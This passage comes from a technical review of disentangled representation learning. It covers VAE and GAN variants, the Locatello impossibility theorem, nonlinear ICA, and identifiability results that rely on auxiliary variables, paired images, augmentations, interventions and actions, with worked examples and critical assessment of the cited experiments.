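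The experiment shows the order in which factors become worth encoding, but the model received the factors separately, so it could not have mixed them. A full autoencoder trained on coloured dSprites did separate position, size, shape, rotation and colour, with sharp reconstructions. Burgess and colleagues judged this by looking at decoded images.

InfoGAN (2016) starts from a generative adversarial network. Its generator receives ordinary noise z and a few extra variables c, which the designer draws independently of one another. Nothing in adversarial training alone makes the generator use c in a recognisable way. A recognition network Q therefore tries to recover c from the generated image, and both networks are rewarded for

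E[log Q(c | G(z, c))] + H(c)

which is a lower bound on the mutual information between c and the image. This reward makes each variable in c have a visible effect, but one variable may still control two factors at once.

InfoGAN did poorly on dSprites when Kim and Mnih, who proposed the competing FactorVAE, tested it. They used a more stable version with four continuous variables and one three-category variable, to match the factors. It learned only the scale, and the categorical variable, meant for shape, carried some information about position instead. They suspected that InfoGAN was sensitive to the architecture, which they had not tuned much. *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024) combines the two methods by applying FactorVAE's total correlation penalty to the codes that InfoGAN's recognition network recovers.

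| Method | What it adds to the ordinary loss | How it computes this |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | More weight on all three KL terms | Closed formula |
| FactorVAE | More weight on total correlation | Discriminator and shuffled codes |
| β-TCVAE | More weight on total correlation | Code densities within a batch |
| DIP-VAE | Penalty on covariance | Covariance within a batch |
| AnnealedVAE | Rising target for the whole KL term | Closed formula |
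| InfoGAN | Reward for information about chosen inputs | Recognition network |

### Why coordinates line up with visible factors

None of these losses has a term for pose or colour, yet single coordinates often match factors that people would name. Burgess and colleagues suggested that this comes from a technical shortcut in the encoder, which gives each coordinate its own noise level but always keeps the noise in different coordinates independent. If position needs high precision and colour does not, the encoder can only give them different precision by keeping them in different coordinates.

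A small calculation shows how the preference arises. Suppose that a step of size 1 along some coordinate changes the decoded image by a distance s, measured in standard deviations of the decoder's Gaussian. Noise of size σ then adds ½s²σ² to the reconstruction error. Together with the part of the KL term that depends on σ, the coordinate costs

½ (s²σ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The best noise level is σ² = 1/(1 + s²), and at that level the cost is ½ ln(1 + s²).

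Now let position have s = 4 and colour s = 1, with effects on the pixels at right angles to each other. In separate coordinates they add ½ ln 17 + ½ ln 2, or 1.76 nats, to the loss. If we rotate the axes by 45°, each coordinate changes both position and colour, with s² = 8.5, and together they add ln 9.5, or 2.25 nats. The means μ contribute the same amount either way, so the mixed code's loss is about half a nat higher per image. An encoder that could output correlated noise would avoid this increase by rotating its noise along with the axes. The result is compatible with Emile Mathieu and colleagues' proof that rotating the code leaves the objective unchanged, because their rotation also turns the noise.

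Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) showed in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* that independent noise pushes the decoder towards coordinates whose effects on the image are locally at right angles. Principal component analysis also finds perpendicular directions, but it uses the same ones for the whole dataset, while a VAE's directions can vary across the latent space.

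This argument doesn't determine the axes when two factors affect the pixels equally. If a ball's horizontal and vertical positions both have s = 4, for example, every pair of perpendicular axes gives the same loss. Higgins and colleagues still found that position coordinates usually followed the horizontal and vertical axes, but they noted that this was not guaranteed. A separate penalty on total correlation, which a β-VAE lacks, could favor those axes if the positions fill a square, because the diagonal coordinates are then dependent.

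*Disentangling Granularity* (Chen, Xiang and Wang, 2025) reports a 2021 finding by Zietlow and colleagues that VAE-based methods all succeed because the true factors of the test datasets happen to lie close to the non-linear principal components that a VAE extracts anyway. Small changes to the local correlations between pixels can weaken this match. Good scores on dSprites therefore partly reflect the dataset itself. Neither the noise argument nor a tight budget gives any reason to expect a coordinate for something that affects as few pixels as a driver's sideways glance.

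### Newer versions

Several newer models use a different kind of code or decoder. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) replaces each continuous coordinate with a choice among K discrete values and adds FactorVAE's adversarial penalty. Discrete values suit factors such as shape, which Kim and Mnih's Gaussian coordinates could not capture reliably. They also prevent the encoder from rotating the axes by a small angle, which may help align the coordinates with the factors.

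Other researchers, such as Wu and Zheng in *Factorized Diffusion Autoencoder* (2024), use a diffusion model as the decoder, which produces an image from noise in many small steps. Such a decoder can fill in realistic detail that the code leaves out, so even a short code can produce a sharp image. However, sharper images are not evidence that the code is better separated.

Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural (2025), in *L-VAE*, tried to remove the search for β. They were partly responding to a comparison of 12,000 models, covered in the next section, which found that such settings matter a great deal. If R is the reconstruction error and K the KL term, their loss is

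R/a + K/b + a + b

The weights a and b are trained along with the networks, and the effective β is a/b. The learned β was 1.39 for dSprites, 2.34 for Falcor3D (a living room under changing light), 1.05 for MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) and 0.95 for Isaac3D (a robot arm in a kitchen).

For fixed R and K, this loss is smallest at a = √R and b = √K, so β tends towards √(R/K). That ratio depends on the relative size of the two losses, not on how well the factors are separated. Measuring pixel errors on another scale would change it.

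L-VAE's results were mixed. On Isaac3D, it had a lower reconstruction error than the β-VAE (13.0 against 17.1) and a higher FactorVAE score (0.61 against 0.52), but a lower MIG (0.17 against 0.22). On Falcor3D, the β-VAE had the higher FactorVAE score (0.61 against 0.47). Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues still relied on labels outside the loss. They gave each code as many coordinates as the dataset had labelled factors, and used a labelled score to choose the batch size, the learning rate and when to stop training.

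Chen, Xiang and Wang questioned the demand that every coordinate be independent of every other. Their β-STCVAE divides the coordinates into groups of equal size and penalises only the dependence between groups:

KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(group))

If the two coordinates with correlation 0.8 belong to the same group, the penalty doesn't include the 0.51 nats of mutual information between them. This suits a factor that needs several numbers, such as hue stored as a cosine and a sine. If each group contains only one coordinate, the model reduces to β-TCVAE.

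They trained more than 100,000 models on datasets that included dSprites, 3D Shapes, MPI3D and photographs of celebrities. Small groups of coordinates tended to separate simple features, while large groups tended to separate more complex ones. As the networks grew, the group size that gave the best VAE loss first fell and then rose. β-STCVAE had a higher MIG than β-TCVAE on 3D Shapes and on rendered cars, but its MIG also varied more. The comparison is a little uneven, because β-STCVAE had 16 coordinates in eight pairs, while most of the models it was compared with had eight coordinates in total. The user still has to choose the group size.

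*Integrating Latent Block Models into Variational Autoencoders for Disentangled Representation Learning* (Essalih, Khoufache and colleagues, 2026) lets the model find the groups, given only a maximum number. Its LBM-VAE replaces the standard Gaussian prior with one that sorts images into clusters and coordinates into blocks at the same time. Each combination of image cluster and coordinate block has a Gaussian prior with its own mean and variance. Coordinates therefore join the same block when their values behave alike across the image clusters, but they do not necessarily describe the same factor.

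On 3D Shapes, one block controlled only the orientation of the object, another the colour of the wall and another the object's size. A further block mixed the object's colour and shape with the colour of the floor. The average scores over ten runs were:

| Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Best rival with an extra penalty | 0.62 | 0.85 |
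| LBM-VAE | 0.45 | 0.90 |

A model built to use blocks should do worse on MIG, which penalises spreading a factor over several coordinates. LBM-VAE's DCI score may be inflated, because it had 15 coordinates and its rivals had ten, and Joshi and colleagues found that such a difference can raise the score. Essalih and colleagues also set the maximum number of blocks to six, the number of true factors, and the number of image clusters to four, the number of object shapes. On handwritten digits, where they tested only the clustering of images, the clusters matched the digits with 75% accuracy, less than dedicated clustering models achieve.

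## Why independence alone does not determine the factors

The methods in the previous section reward codes with independent coordinates. Even if a method achieves perfect reconstruction and a total correlation of zero, the coordinates of its code may still mix the factors.

### Two Gaussian factors turned by 45°

Let z₁ be the size of a ball and z₂ its brightness, each measured from its average, and let the two be independent standard Gaussians. Define two new coordinates:

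u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The variables u and v each have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and since they are jointly Gaussian, they are independent. The pair (u, v) therefore has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). But raising u makes the ball larger and brighter, while raising v makes it larger and dimmer.

A decoder for the new code can undo the rotation before drawing the ball, so it produces every image with the same probability as the original decoder. We therefore cannot determine from the images or the independence of the coordinates which code represents size and brightness separately.

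### The impossibility theorem

This might look like a quirk of Gaussians. On a square board, for example, x and y are independent but the diagonal coordinates are not. However, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the same problem arises for any independent factors once codes can be non-linear. Their Theorem 1 covers two or more factors with a density p(z) = p(z₁) p(z₂) … p(z_d). For any such factors, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the set of possible factor values onto itself, for which:

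- f(z) has the same distribution as z;
- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is non-zero for every i and j, almost everywhere.

The second condition means that a change in any one factor changes every coordinate of f(z). The proof constructs f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Multiply the result by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries.
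4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

Only step 3 mixes the coordinates. Suppose a ball is at (0.9, 0.5) on a square board with sides of length 1. Its Gaussian values are 1.28 and 0. The 45° formula above turns them into 0.91 and 0.91, so the new code is (0.82, 0.82). If the ball moves straight up to (0.9, 0.9), the code becomes (0.97, 0.50). The vertical move changes both numbers, yet over the whole board the new coordinates are independent and uniform, just as x and y are. Independence singles out x and y on this board only if we allow only straight axes.

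An encoder that separates the coordinates of z mixes those of f(z), and vice versa. Both sets of factors, each with its own decoder, generate the same images with the same probabilities. A method trained only on images must therefore treat the two cases alike, and it will fail to separate the factors in at least one. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that more data does not help. The theorem covers only independent factors, but they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

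### Non-linear independent component analysis

Statisticians had met this problem earlier in independent component analysis (ICA), which treats data as a mixture x = f(s) of independent sources s and tries to recover the sources. The standard example is a party where several microphones each record a mixture of voices. If f is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, ICA can recover the sources up to their order and scale. Two Gaussian sources with equal variance stay independent when rotated by 45°, so independence can't distinguish the original sources from the rotated ones.

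Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed that the non-linear version has far too many solutions. As *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) explains, for any two variables x₁ and x₂ one can build a function g(x₁, x₂) that is independent of x₁. The usual choice, known as the Darmois construction, is

g = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

If x₁ is a person's height and x₂ their weight, g is the percentile of their weight among people of the same height. This percentile is uniformly distributed at every height, so it is independent of height. Height and this percentile are therefore a valid pair of independent components, and so are weight and the percentile of height among people of the same weight. With photographs, we could likewise treat the brightness of any single pixel as a factor. Requiring non-Gaussian sources no longer helps, because a non-linear function can give each component any distribution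 we like.

Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) note in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that the construction produces independent components even if the true sources were dependent. Independent coordinates are therefore not evidence that the world has independent factors.

*Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (Locatello, 2021) explains what the 2019 theorem adds to the older result. The theorem allows observations to contain random noise and to have more dimensions than the factors, as images do. It also shows that the alternative codes can be completely mixed, whereas the older result only constructs alternative solutions.

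### The experiment with 12,600 models

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods work in practice by training 12,600 models. They trained β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, AnnealedVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE on seven datasets, each with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting weights. Every model had the same convolutional architecture and ten latent coordinates. The longer journal version adds a dataset of images of a real robot arm (MPI3D), which brings the total to 14,400 models.

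On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Regularisation strength explained another 22%, though this figure depends on which six values were tested. The remaining 41% came from the seed, which therefore mattered more than the method. No method was consistently the best, and a lucky seed with poor settings often scored higher than an unlucky seed with good ones.

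This would matter less if users could recognise a good run without labels, but the disentanglement scores all require them. Locatello and colleagues tested whether quantities that don't require labels, including the reconstruction error, the KL term and the total correlation, could be used instead. None of them tracked the disentanglement scores consistently.

They also tried choosing the method and strength on one labelled dataset and reusing them on another. The table gives the journal version's figures for how often the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model with a different seed:

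| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same measure | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different measure | 62.1% | 52.7% |

The 2019 figures are within about two points of these. Random choice would score about 50%, so settings from another dataset were only a little better than guessing. A user also can't tell from good settings which seeds worked. Duan and colleagues (2019) have since proposed selecting models by the stability of their results, a method the study did not test.

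The penalties reduced correlation, but often not in the codes that people use. Most of them act on sampled codes, which include the encoder's noise, whereas users normally keep only the means. Locatello and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to 10,000 codes of each kind and computed its total correlation. As regularisation increased, total correlation generally fell for the sampled codes. For the means, it rose substantially in β-VAE and β-TCVAE and less strongly in FactorVAE, but stayed low in DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the covariance of the means directly.

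Noise can hide dependence. Suppose two means each have variance 0.2 and their correlation is 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise with variance 0.8. The sampled codes then have a correlation of only 0.18 and a total correlation of about 0.02 nats, compared with 0.83 nats for the means.

The measures agreed only in part. MIG and DCI disentanglement tended to rank models similarly, as did the FactorVAE score and the older classifier score, but how closely they agreed varied between datasets. Even measures that usually agree can rank particular models differently. Locatello and colleagues show a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I, both trained on 3D Shapes, whose decoded images look about equally well separated. The FactorVAE has the higher MIG (0.66 against 0.33) but the lower DCI disentanglement (0.77 against 0.94). One possible reason is that DIP-VAE-I can split a factor across several coordinates,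 which lowers MIG but not DCI disentanglement.

Locatello lists the study's limits. Nearly all the images were synthetic, and the models shared one architecture, one code length and a batch size of 64, while the original β-TCVAE paper used a batch size of 2,048. But the factors in the data were few, independent and evenly distributed, which suited the methods. Natural photographs would probably be harder.

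### Restrictions on how factors produce images

Theorem 1 allows any generating function, however complicated. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data may have structure that a suitable model could exploit. VAE training already favors some codes over others that fit the data equally well, because the model's noise is independent across latent dimensions and certain rotations of the code therefore increase the loss. But to guarantee disentanglement, the favored code must also match how the data was generated, which requires an assumption about the data too.

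Many such assumptions concern the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the generating function. Its column j is the direction in which the image changes when factor j increases slightly. Suppose that moving the ball sideways and moving it up change the image in perpendicular directions and at the same rate. For the warped code on the square board, the corresponding directions meet at about 133° when the ball is at (0.9, 0.5), so a rule that requires perpendicular directions would reject that code.

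*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) compares several restrictions of this kind. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, also cite a proof by Horan and colleagues (2021) for local isometries. For independent factors, the position is roughly this:

| Restriction | Effect of small changes in the factors | Are the factors recoverable? |
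|---|---|---|
| Local isometry | At right angles, equally large everywhere | Yes, apart from Gaussian cases |
| Conformal map | At right angles, equally large at any one point | Yes, apart from Gaussian cases |
| Orthogonal columns | At right angles, of any size | Only in a weaker, local sense |
| Volume preservation | Any angles, but volumes stay the same | No, many false solutions remain |

Local isometry is a strong assumption. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) shows that if the data have only as many dimensions as there are factors, a locally isometric function can only rotate, reflect and shift the factors. Images have far more pixels than factors, so the function can also curve, as a sheet of paper can be rolled up without stretching. But even simple images violate the assumption. When a ball's diameter doubles, the squared pixel change from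 a small movement roughly doubles, because movement affects only the edge. The squared change from a small increase in brightness quadruples, because brightness affects the whole area. Since the two grow at different rates, the function cannot be a conformal map either.

Orthogonal columns are more plausible. Gresele and colleagues argue for them with the party example: the speakers did not choose their positions to suit the microphones or one another, so each voice should affect the recordings in its own way. In a space with many dimensions, directions chosen independently at random are nearly perpendicular. Gresele and colleagues measure departures from this with

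c = Σ log ‖column j‖ − log |det J|

which is zero when the columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise. With two factors it equals −ln sin θ, where θ is the angle between the columns, so the 133° example gives about 0.30.

They proved that c is positive on average for every Darmois solution if the observed variables are dependent. They proved the same for the construction behind Theorem 1 if the true function is conformal and the rotation mixes at least one non-Gaussian factor with others. In 1,000 simulations with two sources, c was clearly above zero for every Darmois solution they learned. These results rule out well-known false solutions, but others remain. For example, if the ball's position follows a round Gaussian distribution, x and y are independent, and changing them moves the ball in perpendicular directions. The same is true of the ball's distance from the center and its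 angle.

The condition also fails for some ordinary images. If a long bar is tilted at 45°, moving it right changes almost the same pixels as moving it down, so the changes produced by x and y are not at right angles in pixel space. Turning a head and moving a lamp both shift the shadow of the nose. Such effects are not random directions in pixel space, which weakens the argument from high dimensions.

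### Recovery without independence

Simon and colleagues keep the right-angle condition but replace statistical independence with the assumption that every combination of factor values is possible. They also require the generating function to be one-to-one and very smooth. Finally, if the rotation between the directions of two candidate codes stays fixed when factors vary one at a time, they require it to stay fixed when several vary together.

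The proof treats the possible factor values as a cube. Any map from one valid code to another must send faces of the cube to faces. Together with the right angles, this means the two sets of directions must match along the cube's edges, up to order and sign. The further condition extends the match to the interior, so the factors can be recovered up to order and rescaling.

The new result is compatible with Theorem 1 because it excludes most of the functions that the theorem allows. The further condition is hard to check in practice, since it concerns pairs of candidate codes rather than anything visible in the data. The factors also still depend on the shape of the board. On a square board they are x and y, but on a board shaped like a slice of a ring they are distance and angle, because only those can take every combination of values.

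Simon and colleagues trained 720 invertible networks on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. Networks without a penalty on c fitted the data well but failed to recover the factors. Networks with the penalty often recovered them nearly perfectly, even when the factors were dependent. However, the data were designed to meet the assumptions, and Simon and colleagues say that enforcing right angles efficiently in high dimensions remains an open problem.

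In their experiment with image models, they replaced the independent noise in a β-VAE with a more flexible distribution. This should help the codes match the independent prior, but it no longer favours right angles. On 3D Shapes, average MIG fell from 0.23 to 0.06 and DCI disentanglement from 0.53 to 0.18. Scores on dSprites fell too. This is good evidence that the β-VAE's success depends on its restricted noise as well as on the pressure towards independence.

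It is doubtful that factors map one-to-one to images. If one object hides another, the hidden object's colour has no effect on the pixels. An object also looks the same after a full turn, so no single coordinate can represent its angle without a jump. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) raises the general problem of data whose shape rules out a global one-to-one map, and proposes defining disentanglement locally, around each data point.

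Text fits these assumptions even less well. Words are discrete, so a sentence can't change by an arbitrarily small amount, and the function that maps meanings to sentences has no Jacobian, although one could still apply the theory to a language model's continuous activations. One word can also express two factors. For example, "could" marks politeness in "could you help?" and past time in "she could swim at four". Since an ambiguous sentence has more than one meaning, the function from meanings to sentences is also not one-to-one.

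## Extra information that makes the factors recoverable

The impossibility theorem applies when a method is given separate images with no other information. Many datasets include more. Video frames come in order, neighbouring frames mostly show the same things, and a robot can record its own movements. Several kinds of extra information provably determine the factors, each under its own assumptions and with its own remaining ambiguity.

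### A second variable that shifts the factors

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, assume that each image x comes with another observation u, such as a time stamp or a class label. The factors need to be independent only for a fixed u:

p(z|u) = p(z₁|u) p(z₂|u) … p(zₙ|u)

The factors' distributions also have to change with u. For example, if we film the ball with Gaussian size z₁ and brightness z₂ again on a second day, when the variance of its size is 4 instead of 1, the rotated coordinates (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 each have variance 2.5. Their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. The rotated code therefore doesn't fit a model that requires independence on both days.

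Whether the factors can be recovered depends on what changes. If the only change on the second day is that the ball is larger on average, the rotated coordinates get new means but stay independent, so they can't be distinguished from size and brightness. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that this ambiguity always remains when the factors are Gaussians with fixed variance and only their means change.

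Their model, iVAE, replaces the fixed prior of a variational autoencoder with a network that computes the mean and variance of each factor from u. The encoder also receives u, and training minimises

E[−log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x,u) ‖ p(z|u))

The theorem covers n factors whose distributions each have k parameters that depend on u. It requires a one-to-one generating function and nk + 1 values of u at which the parameters vary in sufficiently different ways. Five Gaussian factors whose means and variances both change would require 11 values. The model then recovers the factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each one, which for these Gaussians is only a shift and a rescaling. The condition fails if any factor has the same distribution for every u. For example, the time of day changes the lighting in portraits but probably not the pose, so using only the time of day as u would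 not be enough.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on artificial time series with five sources and 40 segments, using the segment number as u. The correlation between the true sources and their matching coordinates averaged above 0.95, while a plain VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed to recover the sources. Their only test on real data used brain scans of the hippocampus, where they inferred from the recovered sources which regions influence which. Two of the inferred links were anatomically impossible, though both corresponded to indirect effects. This is weak evidence that iVAE found the true sources, since nobody knows what they are in a brain scan.

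According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), the guarantee also requires a model of unlimited flexibility, infinite data, an encoder that can express the true distribution of codes, and training that reaches the global optimum. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew their claim that the theorem covers discrete data after finding an error in the proof.

### Pairs that share some of their factors

In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) use pairs of images that differ in a few factors, without telling the algorithm which ones changed. Their theorem assumes independent continuous factors, a smooth and invertible generating function, unlimited data, and a known number k of changes per pair. Under these assumptions, any model that fits the pairs and has the same structure of shared factors recovers each factor, up to reordering and a separate rescaling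 of each.

The proof works by intersecting sets of shared factors. Suppose a ball has three factors, x, y and colour, and the two observations in each pair differ in exactly one of them. A valid code must keep exactly two coordinates constant within each pair. When only the colour changes, the two constant coordinates can depend only on x and y. When only y changes, they can depend only on x and colour. A coordinate that stays constant in both cases therefore depends only on x.

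The warped code on the square board fails this test because moving the ball straight up changed both of the code's coordinates. The mirrored cars in the reference ambiguity example also fail it if some pairs show different cars from the same angle.

As printed, the theorem also requires that, for each factor, two randomly drawn sets of shared factors can overlap in that factor alone. This condition fails when few factors change within a pair. With seven factors and one change per pair, for example, each set contains six factors, so any two sets overlap in at least five. Intersecting more than two sets would probably repair the argument.

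In practice, the algorithm has to guess which coordinates are shared. It encodes both images and computes a divergence for each coordinate:

δᵢ = KL(q(zᵢ|x₁) ‖ q(zᵢ|x₂))

If k is known, the algorithm treats all but the k coordinates with the largest δᵢ as shared. Otherwise it uses a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence. Here is an invented example in which every coordinate has σ = 0.1:

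| Coordinate | Mean for x₁ | Mean for x₂ | δ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 | Shared, both become 0.51 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 32 | Kept separate |
| 3 | −0.30 | −0.33 | 0.045 | Shared, both become −0.315 |

The threshold is about 16. The decoder then rebuilds both images from the new codes, and the rest of the loss is the same as in a β-VAE. If coordinate 1 held some of the information about what changed, averaging would destroy it and make the reconstructions worse, so the encoder learns to put each change into few coordinates.

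There are two versions of the average. Ada-GVAE averages the two means and the two variances. Ada-ML-VAE multiplies the two distributions, which gives more weight to the one with the smaller variance. For means of 0.50 and 0.60 with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, Ada-GVAE gives a mean of 0.55 and Ada-ML-VAE gives 0.52. Ada-GVAE did as well or better in the experiments.

The threshold is crude. If a second factor in the example had changed with a divergence of only 10, the algorithm would have averaged the change away. Locatello and colleagues write that the threshold always finds the right number of changes once the encoder is disentangled, which seems too strong.

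The method nevertheless worked well. The experiments compared 6,000 models trained on pairs from five datasets with 9,000 unsupervised ones. The adaptive models had consistently higher DCI disentanglement, even though the number of changes varied at random from pair to pair. Sparser changes gave better results. The reconstruction error on pairs was also a good enough guide for choosing among training runs without labels, whereas the earlier comparison of 12,600 models had found no such guide. Models chosen this way were competitive even with unsupervised models chosen using all the labels.

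Extra labels helped only when they were complete. Older methods that rely on being told which factor changed did better when only that factor had changed, but worse when others had changed too.

The MPI3D images show a real robot arm, but Locatello and colleagues built all the image pairs by resampling known factors, so they did not test whether neighbouring frames of an ordinary video would work as well.

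### Augmented views, content and style

Computer vision researchers often make pairs artificially by cropping an image or distorting its colours, which is called augmentation. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give two versions of one image similar codes and different images different codes. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021), von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues worked out what such a code contains. They call the factors that an augmentation never changes "content" and those it may change "style".

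With g for the encoder and x̃ for the altered image, their idealised objective is to minimise

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term penalises any dependence on style, because style can differ between the two versions. The entropy term favours codes that spread out, which pushes the encoder to keep all the content. The optimal code is provably an invertible function of the content, so it contains all of the content and none of the style. This result requires the code to have the right number of coordinates, the generating function to be smooth and invertible, and every style factor to have some chance of changing.

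The result does not require the factors to be independent, and content may even cause style. But the recovery is weaker, because the code can mix the content factors with one another in any invertible way, and it discards style instead of putting it in a second block. A variant with an invertible encoder keeps the style information, but the remaining coordinates are not guaranteed to be free of content.

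Von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated five content and five style factors and used non-linear regression to predict each group from the code:

| Simulated data | R² for content | R² for style |
|---|---|---|
| Every style factor changes | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Each style factor changes with probability 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| As above, with dependence inside each group | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| As above, with style also depending on content | 0.99 | 0.80 |

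When content causes style, content alone predicts style, so the score of 0.80 doesn't necessarily mean that style leaked into the code. The score of 0.37 is harder to explain without leakage, because content and style were independent in that simulation and a code containing only content should have scored close to zero.

They also rendered images of seven kinds of object with known position, rotation and lighting. The scores below show how well a probe recovered some of the factors after training with standard augmentations:

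| Augmentation | Object class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Colour distortion removed hue from the code and cropping alone removed position, much as the theory predicts. Neither augmentation changes an object's class, so both codes should also have kept the class, but the class scores fit this prediction less well. When von Kügelgen and colleagues changed the hues in the renderer instead of distorting the pixels, the class score was 1.00, so editing pixels is evidently not the same as changing only one factor.

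This test uses complex images, but not photographs. In *Towards Disentangled Representation Learning in Practice*, Sharma (2025) points out that discarding position, hue and rotation is a problem for tasks such as locating an object. Contrastive learning can also separate individual factors, but only if every factor varies between the two views, a condition that standard augmentations do not meet. Natural video may meet it, since Sharma found that its factors mostly change by small amounts, with occasional large jumps. Locatello and colleagues instead use pairs in which the shared factors are exactly equal.

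### Interventions on the factors

A pair of images shows one scene before and after a change. Interventional data consist of separate collections of images, one from the undisturbed world and others recorded while someone controlled a factor. They are less informative than pairs because the scenes in different collections need not match.

To recover the factors, Ahuja, Mahajan and Wang (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, use changes in the range of values that the factors can take together. Street lamps normally shine only when it is dark. If an engineer keeps them on all day, lit lamps also occur with bright daylight, and the values the lamps can take no longer depend on the daylight. The paper proves that perfect interventions, which set a factor to a chosen value, allow recovery up to order and scale. With imperfect interventions, which alter a factor without fully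 controlling it, each recovered factor may still be mixed with a few others. These results require no assumptions about the factors' distributions or about which factors depend on which.

The algorithm may not even need to know which variable each intervention targets. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) considers two causal variables with one perfect intervention on each. It proves that, under technical conditions, the data determine both variables and the causal direction between them, up to the order of the variables and a separate rescaling of each. No method can remove these ambiguities with interventional data alone.

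These theorems suit laboratory settings, where an experimenter can hold one factor fixed and record the result. They don't show that the factors can be recovered from ordinary photographs, because nobody can fix the age of everyone in a photo collection while leaving everything else unchanged.

### Learning from actions

Under the symmetry definition, a code should change with each transformation in the same way as the world does. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) proves that still images cannot determine how the code should change. For example, each press of a button might change a ball from red to green to blue and back to red in one world, but from red to blue to green and back to red in another. Both worlds produce the same set of still images, but a code that rotates correctly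 in one rotates wrongly in the other. With ten colours, 362,880 different cycles would all produce the same set of images.

The missing information is in transitions, each consisting of an image, an action and the next image. The theorem is narrower than the paper's title. It shows that still images don't reveal what actions do, but it doesn't rule out learning separate coordinates from them. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues themselves reproduced the result of Higgins and colleagues, in which a variational autoencoder learns a ball's position from still images. A second network then learned from transitions how each move changes the code.

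They also trained the code and the moves together. Their Forward-VAE has a matrix A for each action a and adds a prediction error to the usual loss:

‖A(a) z_t − z_{t+1}‖²

The code before the action is z_t, and the code after it is z_{t+1}. On a board with wrap-around edges, a linear code provably needs at least four numbers, two for each circular direction. The matrices learned from 15,000 transitions were very close to the ideal rotations.

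But they had fixed most of each matrix in advance, so that a sideways move could change only the first two numbers. When they let the network learn every entry, the code still predicted the moves correctly but mixed the two directions. The separation therefore came from the fixed entries rather than from the transitions. They tested this only on the small simulated board.

Swarnali, Zhang and Hossain (2025), in *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations*, tried to learn the division as well. Their training data are images, transformed versions of them, and the transformations that connect the two. A learnable on-off mask assigns each coordinate to a varying part, which the transformation acts on, or to an invariant part. The loss has three terms:

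1. The decoder should produce the transformed image from the transformed varying part and the untouched invariant part.
2. The invariant part should be the same for both images.
3. The transformed varying part should match the varying part of the transformed image.

The experiments covered only rotations, but on a wide range of images, including 414 brain scans. On rotated handwritten digits, the predicted images had a signal-to-noise ratio of 30.6 decibels, compared with 24.0 for the best competing method.

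The evidence for separation is much weaker. Rotating a digit doesn't change its class, so the class belongs in the invariant part. Yet a classifier recovered the class with 93% accuracy from the varying part and only 20% from the invariant part. Swarnali and colleagues interpret this as successful separation, but the result looks more like the opposite. The loss doesn't require the invariant part to contain anything. If that part is constant, the second term is zero, and the varying part can describe the whole image.

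Another difficulty is that the same transformation may change the code differently depending on the starting point. If a code stores the column number, from 0 to 9, on a board with wrap-around edges, a step to the right usually adds 1, but from column 9 it subtracts 9. *The Impact of Enforcing Representational Consistency of Identical Transformations for Disentangled Representation* (Jung, Kim and colleagues) analyses this problem for three common designs: codes that move by addition, codes that move by general matrices, and codes that wrap many values onto one point of a circle.

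Their alternative uses the Cayley transform, which sends a number t to the angle 2 arctan t. Each number then has its own point on the circle, and a fixed grid of allowed points encourages equal steps to have equal representations. They report better disentanglement and better handling of new combinations of factors in supervised settings. These results show what the design can represent, but not that it would find the factors with little supervision.

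### Experiments that leave the object unchanged

An action can also reveal a factor without altering it, as weighing an object reveals its mass. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues proved their theorem about minimal codes for this kind of action. In the theorem's general form, whatever a group of experiments has in common is separated from the rest.

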